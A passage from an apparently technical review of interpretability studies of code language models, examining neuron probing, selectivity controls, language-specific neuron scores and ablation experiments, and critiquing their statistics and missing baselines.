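Correlation clustering removes the copies. It uses the same correlation measure as the comparisons between separately trained networks, but applies it to neurons within one network. The distance between two neurons is one minus the absolute value of their correlation, so a correlation of −0.9 gives a distance of 0.1. Each neuron starts in its own cluster, and the procedure keeps merging the closest clusters while the average distance between their members stays below a threshold. It then keeps one random neuron from each cluster and discards the rest.

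The whole procedure comes from *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues, 2020), which applied it to the English models BERT and XLNet. With a threshold of 0.7, clustering removed 85% of BERT's neurons without lowering the average accuracy of probes on 11 language tasks. That threshold allows clusters with an average correlation of only 0.3, at which one neuron accounts for 9% of the variation in another. Most of the discarded neurons were therefore probably not copies of the ones kept, and the probes didn't need whatever else they carried.

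Sharma and colleagues combine three steps to find what they call the minimal neuron set, the smallest set that roughly keeps the accuracy of a probe trained on all neurons:

1. Find the lowest layers that are sufficient together, and drop the layers above them.
2. Cluster the remaining neurons and keep one from each cluster, unless this lowers the accuracy.
3. Rank what is left by probe weight and keep the smallest number of top neurons that is sufficient.

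Dalvi and colleagues needed 290 to 750 BERT neurons for tasks that label individual words, but 10 to 320 for tasks that classify sentences or pairs of sentences. The word-level probes used the pretrained model, while the sentence-level probes used fine-tuned models, as in the code study, so fine-tuning may explain the difference as much as the tasks do.

### Selectivity

A probe can classify tokens accurately by memorising each token's class, without relying on what the network has learned. To measure this memorisation, researchers train a second probe on a control task. Every distinct token gets a random class and keeps it wherever it occurs, so `(` might always count as a "string". Because the classes are random, the second probe can beat guessing only by memorising them. Selectivity is the first probe's accuracy on the real labels minus the second probe's accuracy on the random ones.

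On the original token data, CodeBERT's probe scored 0.99 on the real labels and 0.77 on the random ones, a selectivity of only 0.22. Code is so repetitive that a probe can label most of a file by memorising a few dozen brackets, operators and common names. Sharma and colleagues then removed tokens that can belong to only one class, such as `=`, and kept identifiers, keywords, strings, modifiers, types and numbers. The scores fell to 0.86 and 0.15, which raised selectivity to 0.71. GraphCodeBERT's results were nearly the same. Earlier probing studies of code models reported accuracy without a random-label control, so some of their high scores may have been due to memorisation.

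It is not entirely clear which data the first pair of scores comes from. The 2024 version reports them for Java, but the 2023 version gives the same figures for Python tokens in 44 classes.

The control score of 0.15 is about what guessing would get with six equally common classes. In the 2023 version, Sharma and colleagues trained the probe on web-development code, tested it on machine-learning code, and removed every token that occurred in both. If they did the same for Java, no probe could have done better than guessing on the control task, because a probe cannot infer the random class of a token it has never seen. The higher selectivity would then come from the change in test set rather than from the network. The new test set is still an improvement, because 0.86 now measures how well the probe classifies new tokens.

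### What the 95% counts

Each transformer layer adds an update to the vector it receives, so coordinate 10 of layer 6 is largely the same as coordinate 10 of layer 5. A count of 9,984 neurons therefore includes much of the same vector 13 times. Dalvi and colleagues saw this effect in BERT and XLNet. When they clustered neurons with a strict threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained only neurons from the same or adjacent layers.

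Keeping only one of the 13 layers already removes 92.3% of the neurons, and a 95% reduction leaves 499 neurons, about two-thirds of one layer. The minimal sets for token tagging in GraphCodeBERT and UniXCoder contain 599 neurons, a 94% reduction, which is slightly short of the headline claim. Reporting how many neurons a probe needs from the best single layer would be more informative.

The reduction also applies only to the probe's input. Sharma and colleagues didn't remove any neurons from the networks, and a selected neuron in layer 12 depends on the computations in the layers below it. "Redundant" here means that the probe works without the neuron. Testing whether the network also works without it would require ablation.

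### Defect detection and the majority class

The table gives the share of the 2,732 test functions that each probe classified correctly.

| Model | All neurons | Ranking alone | Minimal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.5% | 61.6% (29 neurons) | 61.4% (29 neurons) |
| RoBERTa | 48.4% | 57.0% (9) | 56.6% (9) |
| CodeBERT | 64.0% | 64.2% (79) | 65.2% (99) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 63.9% | 62.6% (489) | 63.7% (399) |
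| UniXCoder | 66.8% | 65.3% (29) | 65.6% (29) |
| CodeGPT-Java | 61.3% | 58.8% (9) | 61.5% (99) |
| CodeGPT-Python | 63.6% | 61.6% (79) | 64.6% (199) |

In CodeBERT, 79 neurons do about as well as all 9,984, with a difference of six functions. But the scores are hard to judge because the paper doesn't report the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer.

The majority-class rate follows from RoBERTa's minimal set, whose nine neurons are all in layer 0. For BERT-like models, the probe reads the activations at the marker that starts every input. In layer 0, the marker's vector does not yet contain any information from the code, so it is identical for every function. The probe therefore receives the same nine numbers each time and always predicts the same label. Its accuracy, 56.6%, is the share of test functions with that label, and because this is more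 than half, it is the majority-class rate.

A constant answer scores 56.6%. CodeBERT beats this by 7.5 points with all neurons and by 7.7 with 79, so the smaller set keeps the full probe's gain, though that gain is small. CodeGPT-Java gains 4.7 points with all neurons and 2.3 with nine, so using only nine loses about half of the gain. BERT, pretrained only on English, gains 4.9 points, slightly more than CodeGPT-Java. UniXCoder has the largest gain, 10.2 points.

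RoBERTa's probes show no clear sign of defect information. The probe using all the neurons did worse than always giving the same answer. Each way of removing neurons raised its accuracy to about 57%, and Sharma and colleagues suggest that this may be because the removed neurons were noise. They also consider RoBERTa a good candidate for compression because its first six layers were sufficient. But a probe that gave nearly every function the same answer would also score about 57%.

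Fine-tuning also trains the network to collect information about a defect at the position where the probe reads the activations, which may be why a few dozen coordinates are enough. Running the same probes on the models before fine-tuning would show what information about defects their activations already contained.

### Code search, clones and tokens

With all neurons, the seven models scored between 46.5% and 54.1% on code search, averaging 50.1%. The paper doesn't give the majority-class rate here either, but it is at least 50% on any two-way task, so three of the models did worse than always giving the most common answer. With 604 test pairs, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of two percentage points, so the best score is only about two standard deviations above 50%, which is unremarkable for the best of seven.

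The minimal sets contain 399 to 499 neurons and score 51.5% to 54.0%. Accuracy this close to guessing gives almost no evidence about where a network stores information. It also weakens the authors' suggestion that the models may rely on lower-level features for code search. That suggestion rests on the procedure choosing only layers 0 and 1 for five of the seven models, but the lowest layers will always look sufficient if no layer is informative.

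The scores may be poor partly because the probe learned from the same pairs as the network. According to the 2023 version, fine-tuning used 20,000 pairs from the code-search dataset, and the probe's training and validation data also total 20,000 pairs. If the network memorised some of these pairs, its activations can encode their labels in a way that doesn't carry over to new pairs.

Clone detection is a better case for small sets. Its results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported clones that are real) and recall (the share of real clones that the probe reports):

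$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

On clone detection, a probe trained on nine RoBERTa neurons scores 0.835, compared with 0.815 for all neurons. A probe trained on 19 CodeBERT neurons scores 0.798, compared with 0.805 for all neurons. A probe that labeled every pair a clone would reach 0.8 only if two-thirds of the test pairs were clones. The selected neurons therefore probably carry information about clones, although here too fine-tuning may have added it.

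Token tagging avoids the fine-tuning problem, and its scores are high. CodeBERT reaches 88.6% with all neurons and 90.1% with 299. However, the minimal sets for GraphCodeBERT, UniXCoder and CodeGPT-Python come from layer 0 alone. UniXCoder's 768 layer-0 neurons score 94.5%, compared with 84.0% for all its neurons. Layer 0 has no access to the surrounding program, so the probe is mostly classifying words by their stored vectors. Spelling alone could identify many of the classes, since a Java string starts with a quotation mark and a number usually starts with a digit. A classifier that receives only the characters of each token would be a useful baseline.

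Sharma and colleagues suggest that accuracy rises when neurons are removed because the network contains noise, or because the smaller set relies on spurious features. Another likely cause is the size of the probe. With 9,984 neurons and six classes, the probe has 59,904 weights to fit to 12,000 tokens, so it can easily learn chance patterns in the training data. With 299 neurons, it has fewer weights and is less able to do this.

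Small changes in score, such as a gain of one or two points after removing neurons, may not mean anything. The results for CodeGPT-Java include three token-tagging scores for the complete set of 9,984 neurons: 82.7%, 85.4% and 86.7%. The neurons are the same each time, so something else in the training or evaluation moved the score by four points.

### Several sets that do equally well

Different selection methods find different neurons that work about equally well. On defect detection, a probe on CodeBERT scored 64.2% with the 79 top-ranked neurons, 65.2% with the 99 in the minimal set, and 65.5% with 1,742 drawn at random from clusters. Sharma and colleagues conclude that many subsets of neurons can predict a task about as well as the whole network. Being in one of these sets therefore doesn't make a neuron the network's defect detector, because another set might do just as well without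 it.

For English models, Sajjad and colleagues attribute such redundancy partly to dropout, which switches off random neurons at each training step, so a network does better if it doesn't depend on any single one. They describe a comparison in which word vectors trained without dropout had specialised neurons for word frequency, while those trained with dropout held the same information more redundantly. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) estimates how much information about a sentence's syntax each of two parts of a vector contains. The two amounts add up to more than the whole vector contains, so some of the information must be in both parts.

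The code study does not compare its selected neurons with random sets of the same size. If 79 random neurons from CodeBERT's last layer also scored about 64% on defect detection, the ranking would be no better than random selection. This is plausible because fine-tuning could have spread information about defects across most of that layer.

### A good ranking and a good probe

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) included such comparisons for grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender in nine human languages. They point out that a probe's accuracy on its top-ranked neurons depends on both the ranking and the probe, so a good ranking can score lower than a bad one if it is tested with a weaker classifier.

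To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov paired each of two classifiers with every ranking. One classifier was a linear probe like the one used for code, and the other, the Gaussian probe, models the activations of each class as a bell curve. Each probe produced a ranking. A third ranking, called probeless, uses no classifier and orders neurons by how much their average activation differs between classes, so a neuron that averages 0.9 for past tense and 0.2 for present tense scores 0.7. Antverg and Belinkov also reversed each ranking, putting the supposedly least useful neurons first, and added a random one.

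In almost half of the 156 combinations of language, property and layer tested, every ranking did better than random and random did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, one classifier did better with random or reversed rankings than the other did with its own best neurons. The Gaussian probe was sometimes stronger but also less selective, so some of its advantage came from memorising words. Even the linear probe did better on small sets of neurons when it used the Gaussian probe's ranking instead of its own.

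For code, this means that the 64.2% from 79 neurons reflects both the ranking and the linear probe. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In the 2023 version, they also tried the probeless ranking on token tagging and defect detection. They found similar reductions but left open whether it selected the same neurons.

Antverg and Belinkov also object that a probe finds information that the model may not use. They shifted the activations of selected neurons from the average for one value of a property towards the average for another, then checked whether the model's predicted word changed only in that property, as when "makes" becomes "made". In the last layer, shifting 80 neurons from the probeless ranking changed only the number of the predicted word in 40% of Spanish predictions. That share levelled off at 23% with 150 neurons from the linear ranking, and at 16% with 140 from the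 Gaussian ranking.

The probeless ranking usually had lower probe accuracy than the other two, but it was better at finding neurons that affected the output. So the ranking that gives the best probe may not be the best guide to what the network uses. Nobody seems to have repeated this comparison for program properties, where a parser could check whether the changed prediction is still valid code.

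### Probes limited to a few neurons

One can also limit the number of neurons a probe uses from the start, instead of training it on all neurons and ranking them afterwards. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained probes on at most $k$ neurons, with $k$ between 1 and 256. With $k = 1$, the probe is close to the threshold test, except that a low activation can also count as a "yes". They studied seven general-purpose Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One of the ten groups of properties they tested was the programming language of GitHub files.

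Trying every combination of $k$ neurons quickly becomes impractical as $k$ grows, since a layer of 2,048 neurons contains about 2.1 million pairs and 1.4 billion triples. Gurnee and colleagues first kept the neurons whose average activation differed most between the classes. For small $k$, they then used an algorithm that provably finds the best combination among those. For larger $k$, they trained a probe, kept the neurons with the largest weights, retrained the probe on those alone, and repeated this with fewer and fewer neurons. A probe with so few weights has little capacity to memorise.

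They counted feed-forward units as neurons. Sharma and colleagues used layer-output coordinates, which are less likely to have individual meanings. That may be part of why Sharma and colleagues found so few neurons with a single clear meaning.

One neuron in the seventh layer of the billion-parameter model is active on the word `return` in Go code but not in other programming languages. Since the word is spelled the same in every language, the network must have used the surrounding code to distinguish them. This neuron is therefore better evidence of a learned program property than the layer-0 token results. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the activations of such neurons at zero, the models' predictions got worse mainly in the context each neuron detects.

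The language probes used activations averaged over a whole file, which can't distinguish a neuron that is active throughout Go code from one that is active only on Go keywords. The researchers therefore also examined individual tokens and found that many code neurons are inactive inside comments. "Go code" is therefore probably a slightly inaccurate label for such a neuron, even if its F1 score is excellent.

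A neuron with a high F1 score can also respond to other features. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of its other activations were on section headings, which were rare among the probe's negative examples. The same could happen with code. Suppose a neuron is active on all Go tokens and on 1% of all others. Its precision is 99% in a test set with equal numbers of both, but in a collection where only 1% of tokens are Go, about half of its activations are on other tokens.

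When a probe needs several neurons to detect a property, it can be hard to tell why. The neurons may each respond to many unrelated things and identify the property only in combination. Or the property may consist of parts that each have their own neuron, as "Java test method" could combine a neuron for Java with one for tests. In both cases, the probe scores poorly at $k = 1$ and well at a larger $k$. On average, the properties that Gurnee and colleagues tested needed fewer neurons in larger models. Programming languages followed this trend, but some other properties, such as parts of speech, hardly changed with model size.

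### Measuring responses without a classifier

In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) includes the code study by Sharma and colleagues among neuron readings reported without specifying what population of inputs they describe or how much the result would change with new inputs. Wilam's alternative for Python constructs uses no trained probe. For a `for` loop, Wilam generates one set of prompts that contain such loops and another in which the word `for` appears in a different role, such as in a comment, a string or a comprehension. Wilam subtracts a neuron's average activation on the second set from its average on the first, then divides the difference by the usual spread of the neuron's activations on ordinary code. If the averages are 1.9 and 1.5 and the spread is 0.2, the result is 2.

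The subtraction removes any response to the word itself, which selectivity is meant to guard against. The division puts all neurons on a common scale, which avoids the problem with ranking raw probe weights. Wilam also generates every set of prompts twice, with different surrounding code, and uses the disagreement between the two results as the unit of noise.

In OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code, changing the proportions of different kinds of surrounding code shifted the results by a median of 2.34 of these noise units. Even without a probe, then, the mix of code in the test set noticeably affects which neurons appear to respond to a construct and how strongly.

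## Switching neurons off: programming-language neurons and vulnerability neurons

A neuron that responds to `for` loops may have no influence on the loops a model writes. To find out, a researcher can ablate the neuron (switch it off) and compare the output with the unmodified model's. Two recent studies did this with neurons selected for programming languages, and a third did it with neurons selected for vulnerable C and C++ code. In the experiment with the largest effect, zeroing about 1% of a model's neurons left it unable to solve a single programming problem in any of five languages. This result alone doesn't show that the neurons were specific to code, because a model that could no longer write anything coherent would also fail every problem.

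### Zero ablation, mean ablation and controls

Zero ablation sets a neuron's activation to 0, and mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over some dataset. Suppose a neuron outputs 5.2 for vulnerable functions and 4.8 for safe ones. Mean ablation sets both to 5.0, which moves each activation by 0.2 and removes only the difference between the two groups. Zero ablation moves each activation by about 5, so the next layer receives a value that never occurred in training. Any mistakes the model then makes may be unrelated to vulnerabilities. For a neuron that outputs zero on nearly all inputs, the two methods have almost the same effect.

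The basic control is to ablate the same number of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers, since some layers tolerate damage better than others. Several random draws are better than one, because a single draw may include a neuron that the whole network depends on. Testing the model on an unrelated task shows whether the loss is specific to the property being studied. If removing "Python neurons" also ruins the model's English, the label is wrong because the neurons aren't specific to Python. The test programs should also differ from those used to select the neurons, which may reflect quirks of the selection set, such as one project's naming style.

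### Skill neurons in RoBERTa

*Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022) used most of these controls on English text. It studied feed-forward units in RoBERTa base on seven classification tasks, covering sentiment, topics and the logical relation between two sentences.

They began with prompt tuning, which leaves the network unchanged and trains a few extra vectors that precede the input. For each neuron, they recorded the activation at each of these extra positions and used its average over the training examples as a cut-off. An activation above the cut-off predicts one label, and one below it predicts the other. A neuron whose predictions are right only 20% of the time scores 80%, because reversing them makes them right that often. The threshold test on Java methods did not reverse predictions in this way. On film reviews from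 IMDB, the best neuron scored 92.0%, while the whole prompt-tuned model scored 91.6%.

To test whether the model uses these neurons, Wang and colleagues added random noise to their activations instead of zeroing them. They disturbed more and more neurons, starting with the highest-scoring, and measured how accurately the model classified the sentiment of tweets. Accuracy fell much faster than when they disturbed neurons in random order. It also fell more when they used rankings from two other sentiment tasks than when they used rankings from tasks of a different type, so the damage was at least partly specific to sentiment.

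The noise had the same standard deviation, 0.1, for every neuron. Noise of this size would overwhelm a neuron whose activation varies between 0 and 0.05 but hardly affect one whose activation varies between 0 and 5. Scaling the noise to the usual spread of each neuron's activation would make the comparison with random neurons fairer.

They also tested whether the neurons came from pretraining. With random, untrained prompts, the best neuron in the pretrained model scored 78.1% on one sentiment task, compared with 52.8% for the best neuron in a RoBERTa model with random weights. Pretraining had therefore already produced much of the ability. The defect-detection probes lack such a comparison.

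Wang and colleagues also used a form of mean ablation to test whether a few neurons are enough for a task. In the top nine of RoBERTa's 12 layers, they kept the best 2% of neurons for the task active and fixed the other 98% at their averages. With prompt tuning on the reduced model, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 6.8 points on six tasks and rose by one point on the seventh. The selected neurons were nearly sufficient for these tasks, although the lower three layers and all the attention heads still worked normally.

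### Language activation probability entropy

The programming-language studies build on a score that Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, designed for human languages. Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low for a neuron that is active mostly in one or two languages. It differs from activation entropy in that it records only whether a feed-forward unit's activation is above zero, not how large it is:

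1. For each language, measure the share of tokens on which the neuron is active.
2. Divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
3. Compute the entropy of the result.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, and assign each one to every language in which its original share exceeds a threshold.

The default threshold is the 95th percentile of all the shares in the model. Here are four invented neurons, with a threshold of 0.55.

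| Neuron | Python | Java | C# | Shares after division | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.05, 0.475, 0.475 | 0.86 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.10 |
| D | 0.009 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 |

For neuron A, the entropy is

$$0.9 \ln\frac{1}{0.9} + 2 \times 0.05 \ln\frac{1}{0.05} = 0.095 + 0.300 \approx 0.39.$$

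Neuron A is a Python neuron. Neuron C has the highest possible entropy for three languages, $\ln 3$, so it isn't specific to any of them. Neuron D has the same entropy as A but is active on fewer than 1% of Python tokens, so the threshold excludes it.

Neuron B is a problem because LAPE assigns it to both Java and C# if its entropy, 0.86, is among the lowest 1%. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes the general problem that LAPE counts a neuron shared by several languages as specific to each of them. Shared neurons qualify more easily as the number of languages grows. With 12 languages the maximum entropy is $\ln 12$, or 2.48, but a neuron split evenly between two languages scores only $\ln 2$, or 0.69.

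Tang and colleagues zeroed the selected neurons in LLaMA-2 70B and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Chinese neurons lowered the rating for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. In one example, the model with its Chinese neurons zeroed answered a Simplified Chinese question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English. The answer still described standing on the summit of Mount Everest, as the question required, so the change had impaired the model's use of Chinese more than its understanding of the topic.

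Zeroing one language's neurons also lowered the ratings for related languages. For example, zeroing the French neurons lowered the rating for French from 4.19 to 2.50 and for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29.

### Java and C# in Llama 3.1

In June 2025, *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* applied LAPE to 11 programming languages and English in two models: Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, and CodeLlama 7B, which had further training mainly on code. LAPE normally selects different numbers of neurons for different languages, so the study used the same number for each, about 400 by default. It zeroed one language's neurons at a time and measured the change in perplexity on all 12 languages. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. A value of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

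This design controls for general damage, since a broken model would do worse in every language. Zeroing 400 of a language's neurons raised perplexity mainly for that language. In Llama 3.1, zeroing more neurons usually widened the gap between that language and the others. The gap stayed smaller for Java and C#, and to some extent for C++ and HTML. The authors conclude that LAPE can't isolate neurons for languages, such as Java and C#, that are closely related to others.

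To measure how closely languages are related inside the model, they used 581 code snippets, each available in seven languages. They checked how often a snippet's vector was closer to its own translation's vector than to any other snippet's. C# had the best overall results, with the other C-family languages and Java close behind. A line such as `public int value = 5;` is valid in both C# and Java, so zeroing a neuron that helps predict it would harm performance on both languages, as with neuron B in the example.

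In CodeLlama, only English had clearly separate neurons. Zeroing the neurons for a programming language changed perplexity little, and zeroing more than 12,500 sometimes harmed other languages more than the intended one. The researchers suspect that heavy training on code led the model to share neurons among programming languages, but two models aren't enough to establish this.

Most of the selected neurons are in layers 0 to 4, with another group in layers 18 to 22. Neurons that LAPE assigned to only one programming language are mostly in layers 29 to 31, just before the model outputs its next token. Some of them may therefore do little more than raise the probability of words like Python's `elif`, which most other languages don't use.

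### Selecting neurons by their estimated effect

*Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* uses a more demanding test, in which the ablated model has to write working programs for the 164 problems in HumanEval-X, each available in several programming languages. A problem counts as solved if at least one of the model's three attempts passes all the tests. When the model solves around 45% of the problems, its score has a standard error of about four percentage points, so small changes are weak evidence that ablation had an effect.

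Plain LAPE, the first method tried, worked badly on Llama-3.1-8B with C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. Zeroing the 1,693 "Java neurons" raised the Java score slightly, from 49.4% to 51.5%. Zeroing the 2,752 "Python neurons" lowered the JavaScript score much more than the Python score. JavaScript fell from 40.9% to 26.0%, and Python from 46.3% to 42.8%.

This looks worse than the 2025 result for the same model, and the different measurements may explain part of the gap. Perplexity changes with even slight shifts in token probabilities, whereas a program either passes its tests or fails. The second study also counts units in the self-attention modules as neurons. These modules have no ReLU-like function to make zero a natural boundary between active and inactive, so LAPE's first step probably works less well on them.

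The authors replaced LAPE with a programming language specialization (PLS) score. For neuron $n$ and language $L$, it is

$$\text{PLS}(n, L) = \text{average over samples in } L \text{ of } \lvert a_n\rvert \times \left\lvert\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a_n}\right\rvert,$$

where $a_n$ is the activation and $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction error on the sample. The derivative is the rate at which the error changes with the activation. If the activation is 2 and the rate is 0.3, setting the activation to zero should change the error by about 0.6. The score therefore estimates the size of the effect that zero ablation would have, although the estimate becomes unreliable when the rate itself changes on the way to zero.

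To count as specific to a language, a neuron must score at least 1.5 times as high for that language as for any other. The authors then rank the neurons by their highest score and keep the top 1%. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in each language with that language's neurons switched off and, as a control, with the same number of random neurons switched off.

| Model | Language | Neurons off | Before | PLS neurons off | Random neurons off |
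|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | C++ | 2,290 | 47.6 | 6.7 | 31.1 |
| | Java | 1,008 | 49.4 | 27.4 | 51.2 |
| | Python | 4,656 | 46.3 | 7.9 | 37.8 |
| | Go | 315 | 34.8 | 4.3 | 32.9 |
| | JavaScript | 1,148 | 40.9 | 23.2 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | C++ | 1,931 | 79.3 | 40.2 | 73.2 |
| | Java | 1,809 | 76.8 | 40.2 | 72.0 |
| | Python | 9,400 | 76.8 | 43.9 | 54.9 |
| | Go | 6,110 | 71.3 | 4.3 | 58.0 |
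| | JavaScript | 1,463 | 98.2 | 79.9 | 94.5 |

PLS estimates the effect of zeroing a neuron, so zeroing the neurons it selects should do more harm than zeroing random ones. A more informative test is whether the harm stays within one language. The Go neurons in Llama are the clearest case. Only 315 neurons, 0.023% of the total, account for almost all of the model's ability to write Go. Zeroing them left Java unchanged and Python within two points of its original score, but C++ fell by nine points, about four more than when random neurons were zeroed.

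The results for Python are less clear. In Llama, zeroing the Python neurons also lowered the JavaScript score from 40.9% to 9.2%, while zeroing random neurons lowered it only to 37.2%, which means that many of the Python neurons serve both languages. In Qwen, the JavaScript score hardly changed, but zeroing random neurons lowered the Python score two-thirds as much as zeroing the PLS neurons did. Only the remaining 11 points are evidence that the selection mattered.

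The random control is noisy. In Llama, zeroing 2,290 random neurons lowered C++ performance to 31.1%, but zeroing 4,656 lowered it only to 36.6%, so the result depends heavily on which neurons are drawn. The paper gives one result for each set size and doesn't describe matching the random neurons to the layers of the selected ones. It also doesn't specify which code samples were used to calculate the PLS scores, so those samples may overlap with the test problems.

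Zeroing Llama's Java neurons nearly halved its Java score but left its scores in the other four languages within about five points of their original values. This seems to contradict the 2025 study, but the experiment didn't test C#, so neurons shared by Java and C# would appear specific to Java.

### Shared code knowledge or general damage

Both versions of the analysis also produced a "language-agnostic" set of neurons. LAPE selected 14,304 neurons in Llama (1.04% of the total), and PLS selected 12,087 in Llama and 27,086 in Qwen. Zeroing any of these sets lowered the score to 0% in all five languages. The authors take this as confirmation that the neurons encode programming constructs common to all languages.

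A score of zero is consistent with that interpretation, but also with others. In the PLS experiments, switching off the same number of random neurons already reduced Llama's scores to between 8% and 21%, and Qwen's to between 22% and 50%. Switching off any of the selected sets reduced the scores further, to zero, but a model gets zero whether it writes plausible but faulty loops or gibberish.

Switching off a very small set of neurons can reduce a model to gibberish. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, added random noise to a single 30-token passage and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed neurons in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the model in the code study, this took five neurons. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from about 11 to about 1.5 million, which is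 worse than giving equal probability to each of the model's roughly 128,000 tokens.

The collapse can be sudden. Qin and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model "What is the capital of France?" and zeroed three neurons one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after the first, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a similar collapse in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model for images and text, which produced repetitive or empty output after four neurons were switched off.

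Neurons on which every prediction depends would probably have high PLS scores in all five programming languages. If the Llama set of 12,087 neurons includes a handful of these, switching off just those could bring every score in the experiment to zero, and the result would provide no evidence about the other 12,000 or so. The selection procedure does not guard against this, because it compares programming languages only with one another, not with English or mathematics.

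The paper reports no results for non-code tasks after these ablations, so the result is evidence that they damage coding ability, but not that the neurons hold shared code knowledge, because the damage could be more general. Such knowledge may still exist, since the RACE experiment found neurons whose removal ruined a model's Python but not its general knowledge. Running the same general-knowledge test after ablating the language-agnostic set would help much more clearly establish what that set contains. Reading a few of the failed programs would also help, since a model that still handles English but no longer understands loops should fail in a recognisable way.

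### Twenty neurons and vulnerable C code

Al Atiiq, Zhou and Gehrmann (2026), in *Dissecting the Black Box*, looked for neurons involved in judging code rather than writing it. They asked Gemma-2-2b, a general model with 26 layers, to classify C and C++ functions as vulnerable or safe, without training it further for the task. They used 236 vulnerable and 236 safe functions from the PrimeVul benchmark, covering nine categories of weakness such as buffer errors and null pointers.

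In four layers, they ranked the feed-forward neurons by average activation on vulnerable functions minus average activation on safe ones. A neuron that averages 0.40 on vulnerable code and 0.15 on safe code scores 0.25, about the highest value they found. This resembles the probeless ranking that Antverg and Belinkov tested, but it keeps only neurons that are more active on vulnerable code. The authors called the top 20 neurons in layer 7 "vulnerability-selective" and set them to zero. They also ablated whole layers by fixing their activations at their averages, and disabled an attention head.

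| Component ablated | Vulnerable functions still correct | Safe functions still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 neurons in layer 7 | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Attention head 2 in layer 0 | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Layer 6 | 27.7% | 94.6% |
| Layer 7 | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 6.0% | 64.9% |

All these percentages start from 100%, because the authors tested only functions that the unmodified model had classified correctly. Accuracy could therefore fall but not rise, and the results would not show whether an ablation corrected any of the model's original errors.

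The paper doesn't give the number of functions tested, but its percentages fit 83 vulnerable and 222 safe ones. For example, 42 of 83 is 50.6%, 209 of 222 is 94.1%, and together they give the reported overall accuracy of 82.3%. If these 305 functions were all the ones the model originally classified correctly, it had recognised only 35% of the vulnerable functions but 94% of the safe ones. Such a model answers "safe" most of the time, and its "vulnerable" answers may be narrow decisions that almost any disturbance can reverse.

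The rest of the table fits this explanation. Every ablation reduced accuracy more on vulnerable functions than on safe ones, including the ablation of layer 10, after which the model still classified 96.9% of the safe functions correctly. The 20 neurons may carry information about vulnerabilities, but the same imbalance would appear if disturbing the model made it fall back on its usual answer.

Comparing the selected neurons with 20 random neurons from layer 7 would help to distinguish these possibilities, but Al Atiiq and colleagues report no such control. The random neurons should have similar average activations to the selected ones. The selected neurons were chosen for being more active on vulnerable code, so setting them to zero changes the layer's output more for vulnerable functions than for safe ones, whatever they contribute to the verdict. Al Atiiq and colleagues also report no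 test on an unrelated task, or on functions that weren't used to select the neurons.

Another of their experiments gives a reason for doubt. They computed the average activations for safe functions and injected them into the network as it processed vulnerable ones, one layer at a time. This changed more than 45% of the verdicts at layer 14, but fewer than 20% at layers 0 to 9. Zeroing 20 neurons in layer 7 had reversed about half the verdicts, so it is odd that making the whole layer resemble its state for safe code reversed fewer. The two procedures differ in several respects, but zeroing the neurons may have done more than remove a sign of vulnerability.

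A stronger test would try to change verdicts in both directions. Setting the 20 neurons to their average for safe code should turn "vulnerable" verdicts into "safe" ones, and setting them to their average for vulnerable code should do the opposite. If a model usually answers "safe", general damage would be unlikely to turn its "safe" verdicts into "vulnerable" ones.

### Attention heads that respond to safe code

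The same paper mainly concludes that the model recognises safe code and calls a function vulnerable when the signs of safety are missing. The evidence for this comes from the model's attention heads, not its neurons. Each head's score is how sharply it focuses on a few tokens in vulnerable functions, minus the same measure for safe functions. The five highest-ranked heads all had negative scores, meaning that they focus more sharply in safe code. The paper calls them "safety detectors" and suggests that they respond to patterns such as bounds checks.

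If that were right, disabling such a head should make the model call more of the safe functions vulnerable while still recognising the vulnerable ones. Disabling head 2 in layer 0, the only one of the five heads in the table, had the opposite effect. The model still classified 95.1% of the safe functions correctly, but only 61.5% of the vulnerable ones. The neuron result is also evidence against detection by absence, since the 20 neurons are more active on vulnerable code and zeroing them made the model answer "safe" more often. The paper describes the model's default as "vulnerable" in one passage and as "safe" in another, and the ablations support "safe".

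The heads' negative scores may have a simpler cause, which is the length of the functions. The score is

$$(m_{\text{vul}} - m_{\text{safe}}) + 0.5\,(H_{\text{safe}} - H_{\text{vul}}),$$

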